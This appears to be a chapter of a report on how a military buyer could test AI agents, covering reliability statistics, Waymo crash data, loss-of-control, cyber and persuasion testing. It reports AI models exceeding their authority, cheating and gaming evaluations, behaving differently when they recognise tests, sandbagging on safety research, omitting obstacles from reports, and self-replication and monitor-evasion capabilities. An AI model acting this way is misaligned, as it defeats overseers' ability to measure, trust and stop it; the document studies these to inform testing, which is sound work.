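*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The same test would take 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

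Since even good cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars must drive to show that they are 20 percent safer than people. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, they must drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a Gaussian approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula. It also has little effect on the 11 billion, because a fleet with the assumed fatality rate would have nearly 100 deaths over that distance.

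Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to RAND's minimum. The company still has too few miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It also drove many of those miles while running a taxi service, too late for a regulator who wants the evidence before allowing one. Ordinary crashes are much easier to count. An insurers' research institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, using about 50 million Waymo miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

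Giving up on numbers altogether would be a mistake. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defense laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case. Standards are unlikely to require quantification because it isn't practical everywhere, and engineers who only follow the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

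The supply-order agent may be one of the easier cases to test. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible for a slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, whereas the agent drafts 200 orders a day. If a simulated draft takes a minute, 100 copies could complete three million trials in three weeks. A log would show whether the agent pressed "send," so nobody would have to read the drafts. Creating three million realistic situations would be harder than running the trials or checking the results.

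### When the calculation stops working

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, the conditions represent real use, and the system stays the same and behaves in tests as it does in service. Suppose the staff writes 500 situations and runs each 6,000 times. If the agent does much the same thing on every repeat, the staff has closer to 500 trials than three million, and can again rule out only failure rates above one in 167.

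Independence can also fail because an agent's earlier work affects its later work. Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure per input, and note that testing becomes even harder if that chance changes during a mission. The supply-order agent might follow its "draft only" rule for 1,000 orders, then lose the rule when software condenses its history (hazard 6). A million trials that each start with a fresh agent would never reach that point.

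Random sampling can also miss failures that an attacker could trigger deliberately. If one supplier email in ten million contained, by chance, a phrase that makes the agent redirect a fuel order, a random sample would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who discovered the phrase could send it every morning, and the failure rate would then depend on how often the attacker sent it. The staff can still measure how the agent responds to a fixed set of known attacks, but the 3/n bound applies only to attacks like those in the set.

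Updates also undermine the count, because clean trials are evidence only about the version tested. The National Academies committee considers it certain that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data. It wants the Air Force to retrain them on what they encounter, then test each new version on both old and new conditions. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence. If the vendor updates the agent every month and testing takes three weeks, the results apply to the version in use for only about a week.

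A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, and running more of the same trials does not correct for this.

### How far simulation, stress tests and early warnings help

Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies, among other methods. They do not estimate how many miles these would save, and they expect some uncertainty to remain. Simulation makes trials faster and cheaper, as with the supply-order agent, but does not change how many are required. It also adds uncertainty about how closely the simulator resembles the world.

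Stress tests can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose one order in 1,000 comes during a network outage, and the agent sends orders without authority only during outages. To show an overall rate below one in a million, the staff would need to show a rate below one in 1,000 during outages, which takes 2,995 trials instead of about three million. This reduction depends on the assumption that the agent never sends orders without authority outside outages. Unless engineers have some other reason to rule out those failures, showing a rate below one in a million on the other 999 of every 1,000 orders would still take about three million trials.

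A bridge that holds a heavy truck will hold a car, so engineers can often infer from a stress test how a bridge will perform under ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no comparable scale of stress, because its failures are caused by specific and non-obvious combinations of events. They consider stress testing much more useful for finding bugs than for estimating reliability. Still, one unauthorized order may be enough to reject an agent, so stress tests can show that a system is unsafe with far less testing than they would need to show that it is safe.

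Early-warning measures count a more frequent event that comes before the harm. If the ordering system blocks 99 percent of unauthorized attempts to send an order, the staff can show that fewer than one draft in a million leads to an unauthorized order by showing that the agent attempts one in fewer than one draft in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 trials. The staff would also have to test the block, and the calculation fails if the agent looks for ways around it.

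AI developers use early warnings in another way, testing current models for abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that this works only if the dangerous ability cannot arise without the earlier one, and if the gap between the two is wide enough for testers to notice the earlier one in time. They think neither assumption can be rigorously justified at present. They would still run the tests, but without that justification they would not accept them as an argument for safety. The supply staff is in a better position because it can count both the attempts and the failures of the block.

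Combining several kinds of evidence helps less than one might hope. If a developer's last ten products all met their reliability requirement, and the buyer started with no opinion about the developer's methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 92 percent chance that the next one will too. Adding a long test without failures to that record raises confidence, but not dramatically. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for Britain's nuclear industry that never assumes safety-critical software will fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safeguards must provide any further protection. Testing for a failure rate of one in 10,000 is at least feasible.

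### Signs of a bad pass mark

A reviewer should be suspicious if the pass mark is just below what the system already achieves. A team that measures 93 percent accuracy and then requires 92 has described its agent without deciding what errors the team can tolerate. The test budget can also determine the mark. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate limit of 1 percent, so 1 percent becomes the requirement. The reviewer can ask for the calculation that links the mark to harm, and check whether it predates the first results. Human performance provides an outside reference, but it changes too, as when the American road fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

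An average can hide the cases that matter most, as with the ambulances labeled as armored vehicles. If 5 percent of supply orders are for fuel, a sample of 456 will contain about 23 fuel orders, and even if all 23 are correct, the true error rate for fuel could be as high as 12 percent. In the insurers' study, Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers overall but 4 percent more often in Austin, as Clubic reports. Waymo's cars may have driven too few miles in Austin for a 4 percent difference to mean much, but if so, they also drove too few to show that they were safer there. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues more broadly that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

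The reviewer should also recalculate the result under other reasonable scoring rules. Waymo claims 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, counting crashes regardless of fault. The figure for human drivers includes a 32 percent correction for injury crashes they don't report. Without it, the reduction would be about 75 percent, so Waymo would still have far fewer injury crashes. A claim of zero deaths would depend more on the scoring rule. The Tucson news site's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. Whether that death counts depends on whether the rule covers every fatal crash or only those the autonomous car caused.

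The supply staff would face the same choice if the agent tried to send three orders in 2,995 trials and the ordering system blocked all three. If only completed orders count, the agent has shown a failure rate below one in 1,000 and passes. If blocked attempts also count, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.6 in 1,000, and it fails.

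## Testing for loss of control

Testers cannot run a trial of the worst case, in which people permanently lose the ability to stop or correct an AI system, because they could not undo it and so could not repeat it 2,995 times. But they can examine each of the conditions that would have to come first. The system would have to be capable of acting without people's help and do something it had no authority to do, and the people responsible would have to fail to stop it.

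| Part of the hazard | Question about the supply-order agent | What a tester could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to act alone | Could it keep itself running without the staff? | Success rate on tasks of that kind in a sandbox |
| Tendency to exceed authority | Does it send orders it may only draft? | Share of runs with an unauthorized action |
| People's ability to stop it | Can the staff halt it before the trucks leave? | Time from the first unauthorized action to a complete stop |
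| Permanent loss of control | Is it beyond anyone's power to correct? | Nothing that a trial could supply |

In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A tester would still have to decide how reliably people must be able to do these things. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, separates four levels of failure: an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorized action, a failed attempt to intervene, and a system that no one can bring back under control. For defense, the article proposes that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorized scope, within the time the mission requires. This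 is only one writer's proposal, but it is useful because a program office can write a time limit into a requirement, and nobody has to prove that the machine meant to disobey.

### Capability to act alone

*RepliBench* is a benchmark of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it because few such tests existed. The tasks fall into four groups: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. In one task, the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require.

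In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 percent, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and stay in place.

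A model would need all of these skills in sequence. If it had a 60 percent chance of success at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. But a model might try more than once. In 20 independent attempts, it would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success, unless somebody noticed the failures and intervened. AISI's results cover only models released by October 2025, so they are probably too low for the best models a year later.

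METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, uses a broader measure of capability called the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. If h is that horizon, the curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

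p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

An agent with a long horizon can still be unreliable. If β is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the agent would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it accurately.

A model's time horizon can support an argument that the model is too weak to cause loss of control, although it does not measure loss of control itself. METR made this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had an estimated horizon of two hours and 42 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and operates outside anyone's control. The argument weakens as horizons grow, and METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure them. In January, METR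 (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. Only five take 16 hours or longer, and METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Because there are so few long tasks, the results also depend more on METR's analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but had less effect on older ones. A scoring decision in June had a much larger effect. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task.

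| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, but based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

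Sol's cheating made METR's estimate of its capability much less certain, but the same runs were good evidence of its willingness to break rules.

### Tendency to exceed authority

In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Eurasia Review notes that AISI found no resulting real-world harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

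Ten in 122 is about 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 4 and 15 percent. An 8 percent rate is easy to detect, since 36 runs would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one unauthorized action. The thousands of trials calculated earlier are needed only for an agent that almost never exceeds its authority, and the agents in this test did so far more often.

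In simulations AISI also used to compare two models, GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release, attacked targets outside its assigned scope without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI ran Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so 29.2 percent is not an estimate of how often the released product would do this. The comparison is more informative than either figure because the newer and more capable model made these attacks more than four times as often.

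The best-known case of 2026 was an accident during an evaluation. Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later called the agents' actions an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve cybersecurity evaluations. The incident showed that agents could exceed their authority outside a simulation, but a military buyer could not estimate from one event how often the supply-order agent would do something similar.

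A related problem is that incident counts can rise even when agents are no more likely to misbehave. The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions. It recorded more than 300 in July, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Agents may have become more likely to misbehave, but people may also have used them more, or paid more attention after the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how many tasks agents performed each month.

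Developers now test for this tendency routinely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists evaluations of whether agents bypass explicit denials, exceed their permissions, or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. Gray Swan, a startup that tests models independently, measures how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. Its results across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A model that cheats on a test and one that exceeds its authority both get around a rule to reach a goal, though the two behaviors aren't the same.

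A model's average score is a poor guide to loss of control because a single unauthorized action can cause the harm. The Systemic Risk Index, described earlier, lets users replace the average with a score based on the model's worst response to each item. This lowers the 18 models' scores, combined across all four risks, by 14 to 37 points. The index's grading of loss of control has been checked only lightly. Emmerson and colleagues had two people grade a sample of answers to compare with the automated grades, but only five of those answers concerned loss of control.

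### People's ability to stop it

Far fewer figures have been published on stopping an agent, although the two incidents of July 2026 provide some. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended. Nobody gives a stop order before noticing that something is wrong, so a measure such as "seconds from the stop order to disengagement," used earlier for the armed drone, would miss the delay before detection. Timing should start at the first unauthorized action instead.

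*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Part of the difficulty is that developers watch for misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning gives them less to read. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough measure of this ability: the length of task that the model completes half the time with no written reasoning, which is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that this length could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

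Testing whether people can stop a system doesn't have to wait for better measures of its hidden reasoning. A Eurasia Review article describes a hypothetical logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps making changes. The article says programs should show, under stress, that operators can revoke authority across every delegated process, that independent records confirm the revocation, and that people can carry on essential work without the AI.

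The supply staff could run a version of this next week. A supervisor would revoke the agent's permissions without warning on a busy day, then check the ordering system's log, not the agent's own screen, for anything that arrived afterward. In a second exercise, the supervisor could plant an unauthorized order and time how long the staff took to notice it. Each exercise gives a time in minutes that the staff can compare with how long it takes to load a truck.

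### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* gives a somewhat different reason, that the model reportedly showed more deception than its predecessors. On either account, tests of the model's behavior led OpenAI to hold back a product it had strong commercial reasons to launch.

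It is hard to argue after this that loss of control cannot be tested. Testers can measure whether a model stays within its authority, and the result can change a decision worth a lot of money. OpenAI tested only a warning sign, and nobody has measured the chance of a permanent loss of control. But defense testers also routinely measure warning signs instead of final outcomes, such as when they test whether a radio works under jamming.

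A military buyer still can't use OpenAI's decision as a pass mark. OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and judged the results, and another developer could decide to launch a model with the same results. If the concern was that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessors, the standard was relative and would loosen whenever a worse model reached the market.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). It was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google launched in September, later gamed tests at a rate of 62.8 percent in Gray Swan's scenarios. Gray Swan and OpenAI tested different things, so the results don't show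 that one company passed and the other failed. But they suggest that developers have no shared limit on how often a model may break the rules.

### Models that recognize tests

The main objection to all of these tests is that a model may detect them and behave differently. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. Engineers had to write that software, but AI models can adapt to test conditions without anyone directing them to, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology points out.

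Models now recognize tests much more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate rose from 1 or 2 percent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in an experimental model. Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American ones within months. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

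A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) ran the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). The experiment took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds up, a tester who announced the test would measure a cheating rate about a fifth as high as the rate without the announcement.

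About a week earlier, OpenAI researchers had reported an error in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. The test examined whether an agent respects a warning it meets during a task. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57 to 84 percent of test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 5 to 24 percent of cases in real use.

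Models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially up or down. The study covers only six models, all from the company that ran it, and the test cases match real ones only approximately.

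These findings are compatible with peralice's, because a model can guess the purpose of one test correctly and misread another. Since the error can go either way, and by up to 37 points, a tester setting a pass mark has no obvious margin to add, as they would if models always behaved better in tests. The tests are still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use. A military buyer can reasonably use one to choose between two agents, but has much less reason to trust it when a requirement specifies an absolute rate.

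OpenAI has tried to make tests harder for models to recognize with a method called deployment simulation, in which a new model continues real conversations that have had identifying details removed. OpenAI has used the results in decisions about mitigations and deployment. The method is less reliable for agents because it has to simulate the tools they use, and a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated responses. OpenAI adds that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

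A model that recognizes a capability test could also spoil it by deliberately doing badly to appear harmless, which is called sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests with an automated monitor and found no case in which a model reasoned about underperforming on purpose, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. After that search, in November 2026, OpenAI published a finding that thezvi discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, against 16 percent when it presented matched tasks as work on capabilities. Marcus Williams wrote that there was no evidence of a strategy, and that the model might find such tasks questionable without wanting to refuse them. In most of the sessions where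 OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, so a monitor that looks for such decisions, as AISI's did, would probably have missed it.

For these reasons, a bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think an outside tester can determine before release whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A buyer has good grounds to reject an agent that breaks the rules in 8 percent of runs, whether or not the agent knew about the test. If the rate is zero, the buyer still has to find out whether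 the agent followed the rules or just avoided getting caught.

Whether the agent recognizes a test matters less when testing the controls around it. An ordering system that blocks every order without an officer's approval will do so whether or not the agent believes it is being tested. The staff would still need to check for other routes to the depot, and an agent that recognized the test might not reveal the ones it knew about. But people can search for those routes themselves, and they can time their own response without the agent's cooperation.

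## Testing for strategic misuse

An agent that never exceeds its authority can still do great harm if the person instructing it wants harm. Strategic misuse is difficult to test because the outcome depends on the user's aims, skills and alternatives as well as on the model. A trained virologist may learn nothing from a model's answer, and a beginner may be unable to follow it. Either could also consult a textbook or another company's model. A tester therefore wants to know how much harm the model adds to what would have happened without it. For one kind of user and one kind of attack, this is roughly:

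added harm per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × L

Here N is the number of attempts per year, p₁ is the chance of success with the model, p₀ is the chance with the best alternative, and L is the loss from one success. A trial can estimate at most p₁ and p₀. Estimates of N have to come from police and intelligence work, and the model may raise N by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up.

The alternatives also keep improving. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in its cyber tests, and it later measured a smaller gap. Once an open-weight model can do something dangerous, each new commercial model adds little to that danger. Every developer could then truthfully report a small p₁ − p₀ while the total danger grew.

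### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The most direct way to estimate both probabilities is a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no technical instruction. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The three core tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

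Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the sequence. One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40 and 19 percent. With so few successes, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

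They therefore made a second estimate after seeing the data, pooling results from the three core tasks and two others. By this estimate, a model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is wide because successes on the harder tasks were rare, people's abilities varied, and the estimate is for a new task that might differ from the five in the trial.

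Suppose 100 people a year tried to make a dangerous virus, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success using the internet alone. One would succeed every 100 years on average. If the trial's ratio applied to them, the average wait would be about 70 years, with a range of 38 to 135. The ratio may not apply, since the trial's participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

The trial did find signs that models helped. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without models. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without that protection. The models in the trial are now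 more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and users' skill with them improve.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks are easier to test because a model can carry out the whole attack inside a simulation. AISI built a practice network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so a tester can score partial progress.

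In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the true success rates could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent for the earlier version and from 26 to 88 percent for the later one, so the improvement might be due to chance. The network also had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

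AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. In results published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts put its true success rate under these conditions above 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Its median successful run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had expected no public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

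AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling," according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems right for this network, since a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results. It is less clear that the results are a floor for attacks on a real company, because the simulated network had automated protection but no security staff, and a router error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start.

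In terms of the formula, AISI measured p₁ for an attacker who does nothing but start the model. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, or how well that attacker would do without them.

### How persuasion acquired a measure

In March 2024, Burtell and Toner wrote that researchers had almost no way to measure a chatbot's power to persuade, so an official could reasonably have left persuasion out of a test plan at the time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported four experiments involving nearly 19,000 conversations.

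In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Persuasive effect is the difference between a group's average final rating and the control group's, after adjusting for the initial ratings.

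Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the quantity of information they provided. When the researchers limited the systems to human typing speed and message length, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

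The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

This design relied on attitude scales and control groups, which psychologists were using long before 2024, so it needed no scientific breakthrough. It did need a custom chat platform, almost 7,000 participants and fundraisers who were paid £140 an hour. A hazard may therefore lack a measure because nobody has paid to develop one, and a reviewer who reads "no agreed measure" in a test plan should ask what developing one would cost.

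The new measure still covers only part of the hazard. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the three opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers also point out that a message's reach usually varies more than its persuasiveness, so a propagandist's success may depend mainly on how many people will talk to the system and how often. The study also doesn't set a pass mark. A skilled debater legally moves opinion by eight points, and whether 13 points is too many depends on who is using the system and for what.

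### From test results to levels of safeguards

AI developers deal with this uncertainty by defining levels of dangerous capability and attaching safeguards to each. Under Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, one threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A higher threshold concerned models that could substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. A model that reached the lower threshold needed stronger protections against theft and misuse.

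Anthropic applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 that month without concluding that the model had reached the threshold, which it said it could no longer rule out. Participants in the biology trial began using models from the same series a few weeks later, but even the trial's result would not have settled the question. An effect between 0.74 and 2.62 is consistent with either no help or a good deal of help, and "significantly" is not defined numerically. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a beginner would be meaningful.

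OpenAI's levels for cyber capability work similarly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, models at the "High" level could help with complex intrusions or develop zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is at the "Critical" level if it can develop such exploits against many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

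Diario TI reports that OpenAI has placed both Astra models at Critical. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the version AISI tested, and users need separate verification for its cyber functions.

Neither definition includes a score. OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses) rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The company responded by warning that upcoming models might reach High, but no particular percentage would have put a model at that level. Someone had to judge whether the exercises were enough like real intrusions. Someone also has to judge whether the Zero Energy network counts as "hardened" when it has no security staff.

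A military buyer can't convert these levels into a pass mark, but it could copy how Anthropic handles uncertainty. The requirement would state in advance what happens if the tests are inconclusive. For example, the safeguards could apply until the developer shows they are unnecessary. Experts would still have to judge the evidence, but a program manager under pressure could not treat an unclear result as a pass.

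### Insiders, owners and governments

These tests and levels mostly concern outsiders the developer wants to stop. Insiders already have valid credentials. A system's owner can switch off its safeguards, as AISI does for its tests, and a government can also change the rules on what counts as misuse.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI mentions misuse, but narrowly. Its section on system safety gives the example of minimizing "accidents, mistakes, or misuse" that could cause "unnecessary harm to users, equipment, or other systems." This list leaves out the public, so it doesn't cover an official who uses a model to compile files on the government's political opponents. The word "unnecessary" may also exclude harm that a superior considers necessary. The phrase is only an example, so testers may look further, and they must also evaluate the five ethical principles.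 Laws and inspectors also address abuse of power. But a tester who relied on this phrase to define misuse would have little reason to ask what the system could do to citizens. The manual doesn't explain why it leaves out the public, so the omission is weak evidence of measurability bias. The department may have considered citizens another office's concern.

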